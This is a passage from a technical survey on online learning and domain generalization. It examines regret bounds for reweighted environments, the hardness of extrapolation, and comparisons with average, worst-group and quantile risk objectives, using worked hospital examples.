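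Rosenfeld and colleagues also conclude that after $t$ environments, one more round adds regret of order $1/t$ in the worst case, and no learner can improve on ERM's rate. This corollary bounds the increase in regret from a single deployment, but the predictor's loss at the next hospital can still be large. Suppose the first 100 rounds of the two-environment example are all A. Follow-the-leader plays $b=1$, and if B comes next it loses 2, the largest loss possible. The best fixed predictor's total loss also rises, from 0 to 1.98, so the regret increases by only 0.02. The corollary therefore holds even though the developer's software has failed completely in the new environment.

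### An extrapolating adversary that sees the learner's choice

Theorem 2 states that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against extrapolation. The counterexample is short. Take $\alpha=1$ and two environments with risks

$$R_1(b)=b^2,\qquad R_2(b)=b^4+\tfrac12b^2,$$

and let the learner choose $b$ between $-2$ and $2$. (On an unbounded set, the extrapolated loss below would have no minimum.) With weights of 2 and $-1$, the loss is $2R_1-R_2=\tfrac32b^2-b^4$.

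| $b$ | Risk $R_1$ | Risk $R_2$ | Extrapolated loss $2R_1-R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | −10 |

The adversary looks at $b_t$ before it chooses. If $b_t$ is strictly between $-1$ and $1$, it plays the extrapolated loss, and the learner loses at least 0. Otherwise it plays $R_1$, and the learner loses at least 1. Let $a$ be the number of rounds in which the adversary plays the extrapolated loss.

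If $a\le T/2$, the learner has lost at least $T-a\ge T/2$, while $b=0$ would have lost nothing. If $a>T/2$, $b=2$ would have had total loss $-10a+4(T-a)$, which is below $-3T$, while the learner's total loss is at least zero. In both cases the regret is at least $T/2$, which is at least 500 when $T=1000$.

The argument depends on the adversary seeing $b_t$. Suppose instead that the learner randomizes and the adversary must choose the loss before the draw. For any sequence of these two losses, the best fixed predictor is either 0 or 2 (equivalently, $-2$), because the total loss is a concave function of $b^2$ whenever the sequence includes the extrapolated loss. The learner can therefore run exponential weights on just those two predictors. Their losses differ by at most 10 in any round, so the expected regret is at most $10\sqrt{T\ln2/2}$, which is 186 over 1000 rounds and grows only as $\sqrt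 T$.

*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) had already established the same pattern for losses of any shape with limited slope. Against a deterministic learner, the adversary can center a bump of loss on whatever point the learner is about to choose. The learner then incurs a loss equal to the bump's full height in every round, while some fixed point incurs at most half that on average. Randomizing avoids this, even if the adversary sees all of the learner's earlier choices. Theorem 2 therefore depends on the adversary seeing the current choice, and a developer worried about changing patient populations probably does not face such an adversary.

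### Is extrapolation exponentially harder?

Rosenfeld and colleagues next weaken the adversary by making it oblivious, and they prove in Theorem 3 that achieving sublinear regret is still NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. If any NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, all of those problems could be too, and the complexity classes P and NP would be equal.

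The proof starts from a problem about networks. A stable set in a graph is a set of points with no two joined by a line, and even approximating the size of the largest one to within a constant factor is NP-hard. In 1965 the mathematicians Motzkin and Straus turned this into a minimization. Spread a total weight of 1 over the $n$ points, with $b_i\ge0$ on point $i$, and compute

$$Q(b)=\sum_i b_i^2+2\sum_{i,j\ \text{joined}}b_ib_j.$$

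The smallest possible value of $Q$ is 1 divided by the size of the largest stable set. On a chain of three points, for instance, the two ends form the largest stable set. Putting half the weight on each end gives the minimum, $Q=1/2$, while putting half on one end and half on the middle gives $Q=1$.

$Q$ is generally not convex, so it cannot be the risk of an environment in this game. The trick is to add curvature in one environment and remove it with another:

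$$R_1(b)=\frac{Q(b)+(n-1)\sum_ib_i^2}{1+\alpha},\qquad R_2(b)=\frac{(n-1)\sum_ib_i^2}{\alpha}.$$

Both $R_1$ and $R_2$ are strongly convex, and $(1+\alpha)R_1-\alpha R_2=Q$. The adversary plays $Q$ in every round. If a learner's average loss approached the minimum of $Q$, that loss would give the approximate size of the largest stable set, and approximating that size is NP-hard.

In this proof, every round is the same and the learner knows the loss from the start. The only difficulty is that the loss is hard to minimize. The theorem is therefore about how much computation ERM would require, and it doesn't depend on uncertainty about future environments.

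Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the result as an exponential gap between interpolation and extrapolation, which is a stronger claim than NP-hardness implies. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method exists, but there could still be a method whose running time grows as $n^{\log n}$, far more slowly than an exponential.

The proof also assumes that the regret per round becomes small after a number of rounds polynomial in $n$, which sublinear regret alone does not guarantee. Against the constant sequence in the proof, a learner could test one subset of points per round, weighting its points equally, and keep the best subset found. After $2^n$ rounds it would have no further regret, and each round would take little time. For 50 points that is about $10^{15}$ rounds, so the objection has no practical importance, but the theorem needs the extra condition. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021)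 cites the paper as showing that generalizing beyond the convex hull, the set of all mixtures, is NP-hard. That summary is too broad, since the proof uses specially constructed environments with negative weights and does not cover most distributions outside the hull.

### Noisy ERM and the square-root rate

If we ignore computing time, sublinear regret against an oblivious extrapolating adversary is possible. The method is follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise before each refit:

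$$b_t=\arg\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\left[\sum_{s<t}f_s(b)-z_t\cdot b\right].$$

Here $z_t$ is a fresh random vector whose coordinates are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that, with a suitable $\eta$, the expected regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for $d$ parameters. This result holds for losses of any shape, as long as their slopes are bounded and the learner chooses from a bounded set.

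The case of one parameter shows why noise helps. Let $D$ be the length of the learner's interval and $L$ the steepest slope. Regret is at most $L$ times the total distance between successive choices (each computed with the same noise), plus $D/\eta$ for the noise itself. Raising the noise $z$ never lowers the chosen $b$. Raising $z$ by more than $L$ outweighs any single new loss, so the choice at the higher value is at least as high as both the old and new choices at the original value. If one new loss could move the choice a long way at most noise levels, these moves would add up to more than $D$. The choice therefore moves by at most $\eta LD$ per round on average. The regret bound over $T$ rounds is then $\eta L^2DT+D/\eta$, which equals $2LD\sqrt T$ when $\eta=1/(L\sqrt T)$.

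Each step requires finding the global minimum, or a close approximation to it, of a function that may have many local minima. Suggala and Netrapalli assume an oracle, a subroutine that supplies this minimum. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because simple methods seem to find near-optimal fits for deep networks. Theorem 3 shows that in the worst case the oracle has to solve an NP-hard problem.

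Theorem 4 states that no learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ regret in the extrapolation game. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive it from the known lower bound for predicting with expert advice, in which the learner combines the predictions of several experts. They write the loss of the combination as a reweighting of two strongly convex risks, again by adding and subtracting curvature. But the first risk depends on the experts' predictions, so it changes every round, while the environments in the game are fixed before play begins. As written, the proof therefore establishes the bound for a more powerful adversary, one that can change an environment between rounds.

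A different construction repairs it. Add to the two-environment example a third environment, C, with risk $b^2$. (If the prediction is $b$ times an input $x$, with $x=1$ in A and B, then C is an environment with $x=\sqrt2$ and an outcome of 0.) With $\alpha=1$, the adversary can put a weight of 2 on A or B and $-1$ on C:

$$2R_A-R_C=1-2b,\qquad 2R_B-R_C=1+2b.$$

These are straight lines, and all three environments stay fixed. If the adversary chooses between the lines by tossing a fair coin for each round before the game starts, the expected regret is about 50 in 1000 rounds and grows as $\sqrt T$, as calculated earlier for lines of this slope. The conclusion of Theorem 4 is therefore correct. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (2009) uses independent random losses in the same way to bound regret from below in linear games.

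The same three environments show that the noise is essential. Suppose the adversary alternates between $1-2b$ and $1+2b$, and the learner uses plain ERM, choosing $b=0$ when the totals are tied. The learner plays 0 and loses 1 in each odd round, then plays 1 and loses 3 in each even round. Over 1000 rounds it loses 2000, while every fixed $b$ loses 1000, so the regret is 1000. When Rosenfeld and colleagues write that ERM remains optimal for extrapolation, they mean the noisy version, and the published abstract refers to ERM "possibly with added structured noise". They take the result as support for the view that regularization, meaning any restraint on how closely a model fits its past data, is essential under distribution shift.

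### When negative weights do no harm

Theorems 2 to 4 hold for every $\alpha$, however small, but the environments in their constructions depend on $\alpha$. In the proof of Theorem 3, for example, $R_2$ contains a factor of $1/\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ requires an environment with more extreme curvature. A developer instead has a given list of environments and some uncertainty about $\alpha$, and the theorems don't show that the slightest extrapolation makes learning harder in that case.

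For a given list, the curvature of any extrapolated loss is at least

$$\sigma_{\min}-(E-1)\,\alpha\,(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}).$$

This is what remains when the flattest environment has the largest possible weight and all the others have weight $-\alpha$. As long as it is positive, every loss the adversary can play is strongly convex. Plain ERM then has logarithmic regret, and each refit is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. For A, B and C, the lowest curvature is exactly $1-\alpha$, so the regret is logarithmic for every $\alpha$ below 1. At $\alpha=1$ the regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

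If all the environments have the same curvature, as A and B do, extrapolation never removes it. With squared error and a linear predictor, the curvature depends only on the inputs. Hospitals with similar patients but different ways of recording the diagnosis would therefore be a safe case. A larger $\alpha$ still allows steeper losses, though, and therefore a larger constant in front of the logarithm.

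The game assumes that the loss is strongly convex for each patient, so its average over any actual group of patients is strongly convex too. ERM therefore still has logarithmic regret whenever the extrapolated weights describe a possible population, such as the hospital where 40% have pneumonia. The faster growth and the NP-hardness can arise only from weights that give some patients a negative probability. The table for Theorem 2 shows a sign of this, an average squared error of $-10$, which no actual population could produce. So although the theorems show that reweighted risks are hard to learn from, they do not show this for real hospitals outside the hull.

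The gap in rates between interpolation and extrapolation also depends on strong convexity. It disappears for losses that are merely convex, as Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest it might. For example, if two environments had risks $1-2b$ and $1+2b$, an adversary restricted to mixtures of them could already force regret of order $\sqrt T$ by choosing between them with a coin toss each round.

### Exact risks instead of samples

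At the end of each round, the learner sees $f_t$ exactly, as if every hospital supplied unlimited data. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) criticize this assumption and the restriction to combinations of predetermined domains.

The first assumption matters little for a simple model. Suppose that outcomes in the two-environment example vary around $+1$ or $-1$ with variance 1, and that the learner sees 100 patients each round instead of the exact risk. Its running mean after $t$ rounds then has an extra variance of $1/(100t)$, which adds about 0.04 to the expected regret over 1000 rounds against an oblivious adversary. This extra regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would add about 37,000, much larger than the rest of the regret.

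Li and colleagues prefer a model in which the hospitals are independent draws from some distribution over hospitals. With $n$ hospitals and $m$ patients from each, and a loss between 0 and 1, they show that ERM's average risk on new hospitals exceeds the lowest attainable by at most two terms for the complexity of the model plus

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

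with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Take $\delta=0.05$, ten hospitals and 10,000 patients from each. The first term is 0.009, but the second is 0.86, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. More patients per hospital cannot reduce the second term. A thousand hospitals would bring it down to 0.09.

This model drops the assumption of a fixed list but assumes instead that new hospitals resemble the old ones on average, so its guarantee no longer holds for every sequence. Dwork and colleagues, whose guarantee for a one-time deployment appeared in the first section, let an adversary choose the new domain and still need only a finite total number of samples, but their result holds only relative to their weaker benchmark.

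### Does reweighting describe real shifts?

Rosenfeld and colleagues end by arguing against their own model. ERM, with noise if necessary, is optimal in the game, but it often fails under shift in practice. They conclude that reweighting may suit problems about subpopulations but is probably the wrong way to study extrapolation in general.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because ERM's failures in practice are mostly failures to predict well, whereas the theorems concern how ERM compares with other learners. Practical results seemed consistent with the theory on that comparison. Li and colleagues recount that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many specialized methods on a benchmark suite called DomainBed and found none that reliably beat well-tuned ERM. So the game could still be an accurate model, with every learner doing badly in it.

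Others explain the poor showing of ERM's rivals differently. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute it to a shortage of training domains, and prove a lower bound on how many domains any algorithm needs to get close to the best possible classifier. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples end up close to where ERM does when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Neither explanation depends on whether future distributions are reweightings of past ones.

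*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) disagrees with the other half of the result, that ERM is good enough for interpolation. It bounds the risk on a new domain by the average risk on the training domains plus a term for the distance between the new domain and their mixture. ERM reduces only the average risk, and may increase the distance term by relying on shortcuts that work only in the training domains. This is compatible with Theorem 1, because ERM can have low regret and still be far from the best predictor for the next domain. For example, after equal amounts of A and B, ERM plays $b=0$ and loses one half if the next domain is A, where $b=1$ would lose nothing.

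But the argument about shortcuts is less convincing for test distributions inside the hull. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts, so a predictor with low risk in every training domain has low risk on every mixture of them, even if it uses shortcuts. Recognizing Mount Sinai's images and raising their pneumonia scores would help a network on any mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH patients. The shortcut becomes a problem on Indiana patients, whose distribution is not such a mixture.

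The Indiana example illustrates what seems to be the strongest objection to reweighting. If a kind of input has zero probability in every environment on the list, it has zero probability under any weights, positive or negative. Reweighting therefore can't represent images from an unfamiliar scanner. It also can't represent the shift in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*'s example of a network that has learned to add five-digit numbers and fails on six-digit ones, because reweighting five-digit problems never produces a six-digit problem.

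That paper defines extrapolation without any weights. The learner sees the correct labels on a finite region of inputs and must find the rule that is correct on all inputs. If the set of inputs is infinite and the class contains more than two rules, then for any size of training region, some region of that size leaves at least two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. So some structure has to connect what the learner observed to what it will face. The game of Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes one such structure, and its bounds hold only for shifts that fit that structure.

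## How does regret compare with average risk and worst-group risk?

Even if future hospitals are mixtures of known ones, a developer can judge a predictor by average risk or worst-group risk, the usual alternatives to regret. Both lead to a predictor that stays the same after deployment. We can compare the three approaches by running one learner of each kind in the two-environment example.

### Three learners over a thousand rounds

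The first learner expects 90% of the rounds to be A, minimizes average risk on that basis, and plays $b=0.8$ throughout. The second minimizes worst-group risk and plays $b=0$ throughout. The third is follow-the-leader, starting at 0. Their regret over 1000 rounds depends on the run:

| Learner | All A | All B | Alternating A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $b=0.8$ (average risk) | 20 | 1620 | 320 |
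| Fixed $b=0$ (worst-group risk) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 4.7 |

One formula gives the first two rows. If a share $p$ of the rounds is A, the average loss is a parabola in $b$ with its lowest point at $2p-1$, so a fixed $b$ has regret

$$\frac{T}{2}\,\bigl(b-(2p-1)\bigr)^2.$$

The best fixed choices for the three runs are 1, $-1$ and 0. The choice $b=0.8$ differs from them by 0.2, 1.8 and 0.8, so its regrets are 20, 1620 and 320. The worst-group choice differs from the best fixed choice by 1 in the first two runs and equals it in the third.

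The last row restates earlier results. In a constant run, follow-the-leader loses 0.5 in the first round and nothing afterward. Its later losses in the alternating run add little to the regret.

The fixed predictors have lower regret than follow-the-leader when their assumptions are right. If each round is independently A with probability 0.9, the expected regret is 0.18 for $b=0.8$, about 1.85 for follow-the-leader and about 320 for $b=0$. Knowing the weights in advance therefore reduces expected regret by less than 2 over a thousand rounds, while relying on the wrong weights can lead to a regret of 1620.

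### From low regret to low average risk

Suppose the rounds are independent draws from one distribution $P$, as when patients come from an unchanging population. A developer can run a low-regret learner over $T$ past cases and then deploy the average of the predictors it played, $\bar b=\frac1T\sum_t b_t$. This procedure is called online-to-batch conversion. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, for a convex loss, the expected excess risk of $\bar b$ is at most the expected regret per round:

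$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(\bar b)]-\min_{b\in\mathcal B}R_P(b)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}.$$

The proof treats the learner and the comparator separately. Since $b_t$ depends only on earlier rounds, round $t$ is a fresh test of it, and its expected loss there equals its expected risk. Convexity ensures that the risk of the average predictor is no higher than the average of the risks, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(\bar b)]\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[R_P(b_t)]=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b_t)\right].$$

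Now let $b^*$ be the predictor with the lowest risk on $P$. The best predictor in hindsight loses no more than $b^*$ on the observed rounds, and therefore

$$\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b)\right]\le\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(b^*)\right]=R_P(b^*).$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives the bound. If the loss is not convex, the developer can instead deploy one of the $T$ predictors at random, as *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) describes. For the hospital choosing among ten diagnostic models, exponential weights had a regret of at most 34 over 1000 patients, so the expected excess risk after conversion is at most 0.034.

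The conversion can give a better guarantee than ERM. With log loss, the Bayesian mixture of $N$ predictors has a regret of at most $\ln N$, so its converted version has an expected excess risk of at most $(\ln N)/T$. This bound holds even if none of the predictors is correct, and it equals 0.0023 for ten predictors and 1000 patients. Foster and Rakhlin note that ERM cannot match this rate in general unless the class contains the true predictor. In the two-environment example, however, refitting once on all the data is better. With A at 90%, the conversion bounds the expected excess risk by 0.0019, while the mean of all 1000 outcomes has an expected excess risk of 0.00018.

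Low regret on every sequence is sufficient for low average risk, but not necessary. For example, cutoffs between 0 and 1 are easy to learn from independent data, although an adversary can force regret proportional to $T$. Lugosi and Neu consider this a serious drawback of the conversion from regret to risk, along with the computing time that low-regret learners can need.

Regret can also be used to bound how much worse a predictor does on new data than on its training data. The bound comes from a game in which a predictor's penalty in each round is its loss on one training case minus its risk. Any online learner's expected total penalty is zero, because it chooses a predictor before seeing each case. If some learner has low regret in this game, no predictor's average training loss can be far below its risk. The bound only requires that such a learner exist, so its computing time does not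 matter.

### When environments arrive at random

The same proof works when a round is a whole environment. Suppose environment $e$ appears with probability $\pi_e$ in each round, independently of the other rounds. The expected loss of a fixed $b$ is then $\sum_e\pi_eR_e(b)$, its risk on the pooled distribution, which we sample by drawing an environment and then a patient from it. The learner's expected average loss exceeds the lowest pooled risk by at most its expected regret per round. Rosenfeld and colleagues claim that, for any prior over environments, a learner with sublinear regret eventually does as well as the best predictor for the pooled distribution. When A has probability 90%, that predictor is $b=0.8$ and its risk is 0.18. Follow-the-leader, which doesn't use this probability, has an expected loss of about 0.182 per round.

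Rosenfeld and colleagues understate what we know about ERM when they call this guarantee strictly stronger than ERM's, which they describe as holding only in the limit. By Foster and Rakhlin's finite-sample bound, ERM's excess risk is at most 0.11 with a probability of at least 95%, for a loss between 0 and 1, ten predictors and 1000 independent cases. In the domain generalization game, repeating ERM every round also achieves the optimal regret under interpolation.

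The advantage of a regret bound is that it also covers unrepresentative runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a run so varied that its best fixed predictor ignores every clue that works in only some environments. The learner's average loss then approaches that predictor's loss, even if such a run was very unlikely under the prior.

But a regret bound concerns rounds that have already happened. Suppose a developer has seen ten environments and three of them were B. This happens about 6% of the time when the true share of B is 10%. Follow-the-leader has lost at most about 6 more than $b=0.4$, the best fixed choice for those ten rounds. Its next choice is also 0.4, which has an expected loss of 0.26 under the prior, compared with 0.18 for $b=0.8$. So the learner can satisfy the regret bound and still be poorly prepared for the next environment.

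### The worst mixture is a single environment

Worst-group risk needs no prior. One might expect the objective to become stricter if the adversary could also choose mixtures of the listed environments, but it stays the same. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its parts, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. Hence, for every predictor,

$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(b)=\max_eR_e(b),$$

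where $\lambda$ ranges over all mixtures. At $b=0.8$, for example, the risk is 0.02 in A and 1.62 in B, and every mixture falls between them. The adversary can do no better than to play B alone. Since the two sides are equal for every $b$, the same predictors minimize both.

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) gives the same explanation, that expected loss is linear in the distribution. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves the result for mean squared error and two other measures of risk. The result does not hold for every score a hospital might report. In the X-ray study, the network's AUROC was higher on the pool than at either hospital, probably because it tended to rank patients from the hospital with more pneumonia above those from the other. A network that tended to rank them lower could have a lower AUROC on the pool than at either hospital.

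Extrapolation changes the objective, but the adversary still has only a short list of useful choices. If weights can be as low as $-\alpha$, it gives every environment that weight except the riskiest one, which gets all the rest. With $E$ environments, the one-round objective becomes

$$\min_{b}\left[(1+E\alpha)\max_eR_e(b)-\alpha\sum_eR_e(b)\right].$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied regret over many rounds partly because a one-round game over a finite list does not explain why extrapolation should be harder than interpolation.

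### Is worst-group risk too cautious?

Rosenfeld and colleagues' other reason was that worst-group risk assumes an adversary chooses the test distribution, and there probably isn't one. They see the same bias toward the worst case in how researchers evaluate methods, often on a single test set with an unusually severe shift. The DomainBed comparison, in which no method reliably beat ERM, instead averaged results over several choices of test environment.

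In safety-critical uses, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues accept the worst-case approach and offer regret as a supplement. Caution is justified there even without a hostile opponent, as long as the bad environment can occur and good results elsewhere cannot make up for failing in it. Suppose a loss above 1 means that a patient gets a fatal dose. In the alternating run, follow-the-leader loses 2 in the second round, so a patient dies even though the regret over the whole run is only 4.7. The predictor $b=0$ never loses more than one half.

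A developer who knows the environments in advance can combine the two approaches. The loss stays at or below 1 in both environments when $b$ is between about $-0.41$ and $0.41$. The developer can restrict follow-the-leader to this interval, and its regret against the best constant there still grows only logarithmically. Over 1000 rounds of A, its total loss is about 172, compared with 500 for $b=0$ and 0.5 without the restriction. The same method works whenever the risks are convex, because the predictors that satisfy such a limit in every environment then form a convex set. But neither the restricted learner nor the worst-group predictor offers any protection in an environment missing from the list.

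### What low regret does for a rare group

Follow-the-leader moves toward the predictor with the lowest average loss on whatever mixture occurs, so it treats rare groups much as average risk does. Suppose there are 990 rounds of A and 10 of B, with B appearing in every hundredth round. The best fixed choice is $b=0.98$, and the learner stays close to it. Each time B appears, the learner loses almost 2, the largest loss possible.

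Over the whole run, follow-the-leader loses about 20.4 and the best fixed predictor loses 19.8, so the regret is about 0.56, which is excellent. Yet about 97% of the learner's loss falls on the 1% of rounds that are B. Lower regret would not help, because the best fixed predictor does just as badly on those rounds. The predictor $b=0$ would have cut the loss in each B round to 0.5, but its regret would have been 480.

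This run is hard because the learner does not know which environment is coming. A hospital often knows which group a patient belongs to before it makes a prediction, and different groups can then have different predictors. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, observe that ordinary regret is meaningful only if one predictor does well on all kinds of input. They measure regret separately on each group $g$, counting only the rounds whose input $x_t$ belongs to it:

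$$R_T(g)=\sum_{t:\,x_t\in g}f_t(b_t)-\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\sum_{t:\,x_t\in g}f_t(b).$$

The comparator may differ from group to group. If one group contains every input, the measure is ordinary regret. If every input is its own group, the learner must match the best predictor for each input, which may be impossible when no input appears twice.

*Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (2023) notes that low regret on each group is straightforward to achieve when the groups do not overlap, since a separate learner can handle each one. In the example, two copies of follow-the-leader, one for A and one for B, would each lose 0.5 in the first round of their group and nothing after that. The total loss would be 1 instead of 20.4, and ordinary regret would be $-18.8$.

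Groups such as "over 80" and "treated at this clinic" overlap, so one patient can fall under several learners that disagree. Algorithms exist for this case too, but their guarantees may be useless for a small group. With losses between 0 and 1, a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ is about 32 for 1000 rounds, while a group with ten rounds can lose at most 10. One of Deng and colleagues' algorithms has a bound that depends on the number of rounds in the group instead of $T$, although it needs finite sets of predictors and groups and a further technical condition. They also point out that ordinary refitting guarantees low regret only over the whole population, even when all patients are independent draws from one distribution.

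In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) measures how much data a developer needs to train one predictor that suits every group. The guarantee bounds each group's excess risk multiplied by the group's probability, so a bound of $\varepsilon$ allows an excess risk of $\varepsilon/\gamma$ within a group of probability $\gamma$. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, excess risk of at most 0.05 requires $\varepsilon=0.0005$. The number of cases needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so this takes 10,000 times as many cases as limiting excess risk to 0.05 for the population as a whole. If each patient belongs to only a few groups and the developer can list those groups, another algorithm reduces the factor to 100. We would expect about the same factor from training on the group alone, since only one case in a hundred comes from it.

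### Objectives between the average and the worst

Eastwood and colleagues propose a compromise for predictors chosen once. They assume that environments are draws from a distribution $Q$, and minimize a quantile of the risk across environments. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, quantile risk minimization solves

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{e\sim Q}\bigl[R_e(b)\le t\bigr]\ge\tau.$$

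With $\tau=0.9$, the predictor has risk at most $t$ in at least 90% of environments, and $t$ is as low as possible. Setting $\tau=1$ gives worst-group risk over the environments that $Q$ can produce. At $\tau=0.5$ the objective is the median risk, which equals average risk if every predictor's mean and median risk are equal.

Average risk depends only on the pooled distribution, but quantile risk also depends on how that distribution is divided among environments. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) repeats an objection by the statistician Peter Walley that a distribution over distributions amounts to the old assumption of independent draws from one distribution. The objection is right for average risk but not for quantile risk. For example, 90% of environments could be A and 10% B, or every environment could be a mixture of 90% A and 10% B. The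 pooled distribution is the same in both cases, so the average risk of $b=0.8$ is 0.18 in both. Its quantile risk at level 0.95 is 1.62 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

A quantile also ignores how bad the excluded environments are. A related objective averages the risk over the worst share of environments instead. It is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the superquantile. If 90% of environments are A, the different objectives lead to these choices:

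| Objective | $b$ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at level 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Average risk | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Average over the worst half | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| Average over the worst quarter | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Worst-group risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Minimizing the 0.9 quantile gives B no protection, which is even less than minimizing average risk gives it. At any level above 0.9, the best choice under the quantile objective jumps to $b=0$. Under the tail average, the best choice changes gradually with the level. The worst half, for example, combines the 10% of environments that are B with 40% that are A, so B has a weight of one fifth and the best choice is $b=0.6$.

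*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) generalizes such objectives by ranking the groups from highest to lowest risk and giving each rank a weight. Putting all the weight on the first rank gives worst-group risk, and weighting the first $k$ ranks equally gives the average risk of the $k$ worst groups. Spreading the weight matters because a few outlier groups can otherwise determine the result. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) illustrates this with 16 distributions, including one outlier. Compared with minimizing the highest risk, minimizing the average of the five highest lowered the average risk on the other 15 by 0.168 and raised the outlier's risk by 0.09. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the outlier is a recording error or a real group of patients.

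Eastwood and colleagues tested quantile minimization on camera-trap photographs of animals, treating each trap as an environment. They used 243 traps for training and 48 for testing.

| Method | Average risk | 90% quantile | Worst test trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, level 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, level 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

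Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst test trap, so guarding against the worst training environment did not protect the worst new one. It is odd that the quantile method also beat ERM on average risk, which ERM is meant to minimize. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test traps were too few, or harder than the training traps. On a molecular dataset with more than 43,000 test environments, the results looked more like a trade-off. At level 0.99, the method's average risk was 0.053, against 0.051 for ERM, but its worst risk was 7.16 instead of 16.04. (The published quantiles for group DRO on this dataset repeat those from the camera traps, so we can't use them for comparison.)

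In practice, the developer has only the risks on the training environments. The method smooths these into a continuous distribution whose upper tail extends beyond the highest observed risk. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the smoothed objective diverges from group DRO by favoring predictors with equal risk in every environment. This helped in a test with colored digits, where color predicted the label in training but usually predicted the wrong label at test time. Starting from a network trained with ERM, the quantile method reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for group DRO.

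*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) objects that a predictor's risks on its training environments are a poor substitute for its risks on new ones, and that smoothing is unreliable with few environments. Eastwood and colleagues answer the first point with a bound that holds for all predictors at once, but the bound requires many environments. A developer with ten hospitals has a 60% chance of having seen none from the worst 5%, and would need 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With few hospitals, an estimate of the 95% quantile therefore depends mostly on what the developer assumes about the shape of the tail.

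*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) applies the tail average to only one part of the risk, the squared average error in each environment, so that an environment does not get extra weight just for being noisy. Ordinary anchor regression penalizes the mean of these squared averages across all environments. In one example, 90% of environments have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. The ordinary method needs a penalty of at least 10 to cover the rare shifts. That penalty also guards against larger shifts in the common direction and makes the predictor less accurate in common environments. Averaging over the worst tenth of environments covers the rare shifts with a penalty of 1.

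Tolerating some failures can also reduce the amount of data required. Dwork and colleagues ask a learner to do about as well on a new hospital as the worst predictor that passed a test at the observed hospitals. They then relax the test so that a predictor can fail at a share $\gamma$ of those hospitals. With $k$ hospitals, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to $k$ under the strict test, but to $1/\gamma$ under the relaxed one, because the learner can collect data from a random subset of hospitals. For 10,000 hospitals and $\gamma=0.01$, that is about 100 times fewer cases, up to logarithmic factors. But more predictors pass the relaxed test, so the guarantee is weaker. If 1% of the hospitals are like B, a predictor that fails at all of them can still pass.

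Singh and colleagues argue that the doctor who will use the model, rather than the engineer who trains it, should choose among these objectives, because the choice is a value judgment. Their method trains for a range of tail averages at once, and the doctor picks one at deployment. In the two-environment example, when averaging over the worst share $s$ of environments, the best choice is $b=1-0.2/s$ if $s$ is at least 0.2, and $b=0$ below that. The doctor still depends on the engineer's data, because the 0.2 comes from assuming that 10% of environments are B.

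## How does regret minimization train a model for its worst group?

Worst-group risk is an alternative to regret, but a standard way to minimize it is to run two low-regret algorithms against each other during training. One adjusts the predictor, and the other raises the weight of the groups on which the predictor does badly. After training, the developer deploys a single fixed predictor.

### The model player and the weight player

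Training consists of $T$ simulated rounds. In each round, a model player picks parameters $b_t$ and a weight player picks a mixture $\lambda_t$ of the groups, neither seeing the other's current choice. The model player's loss is the risk on that mixture,

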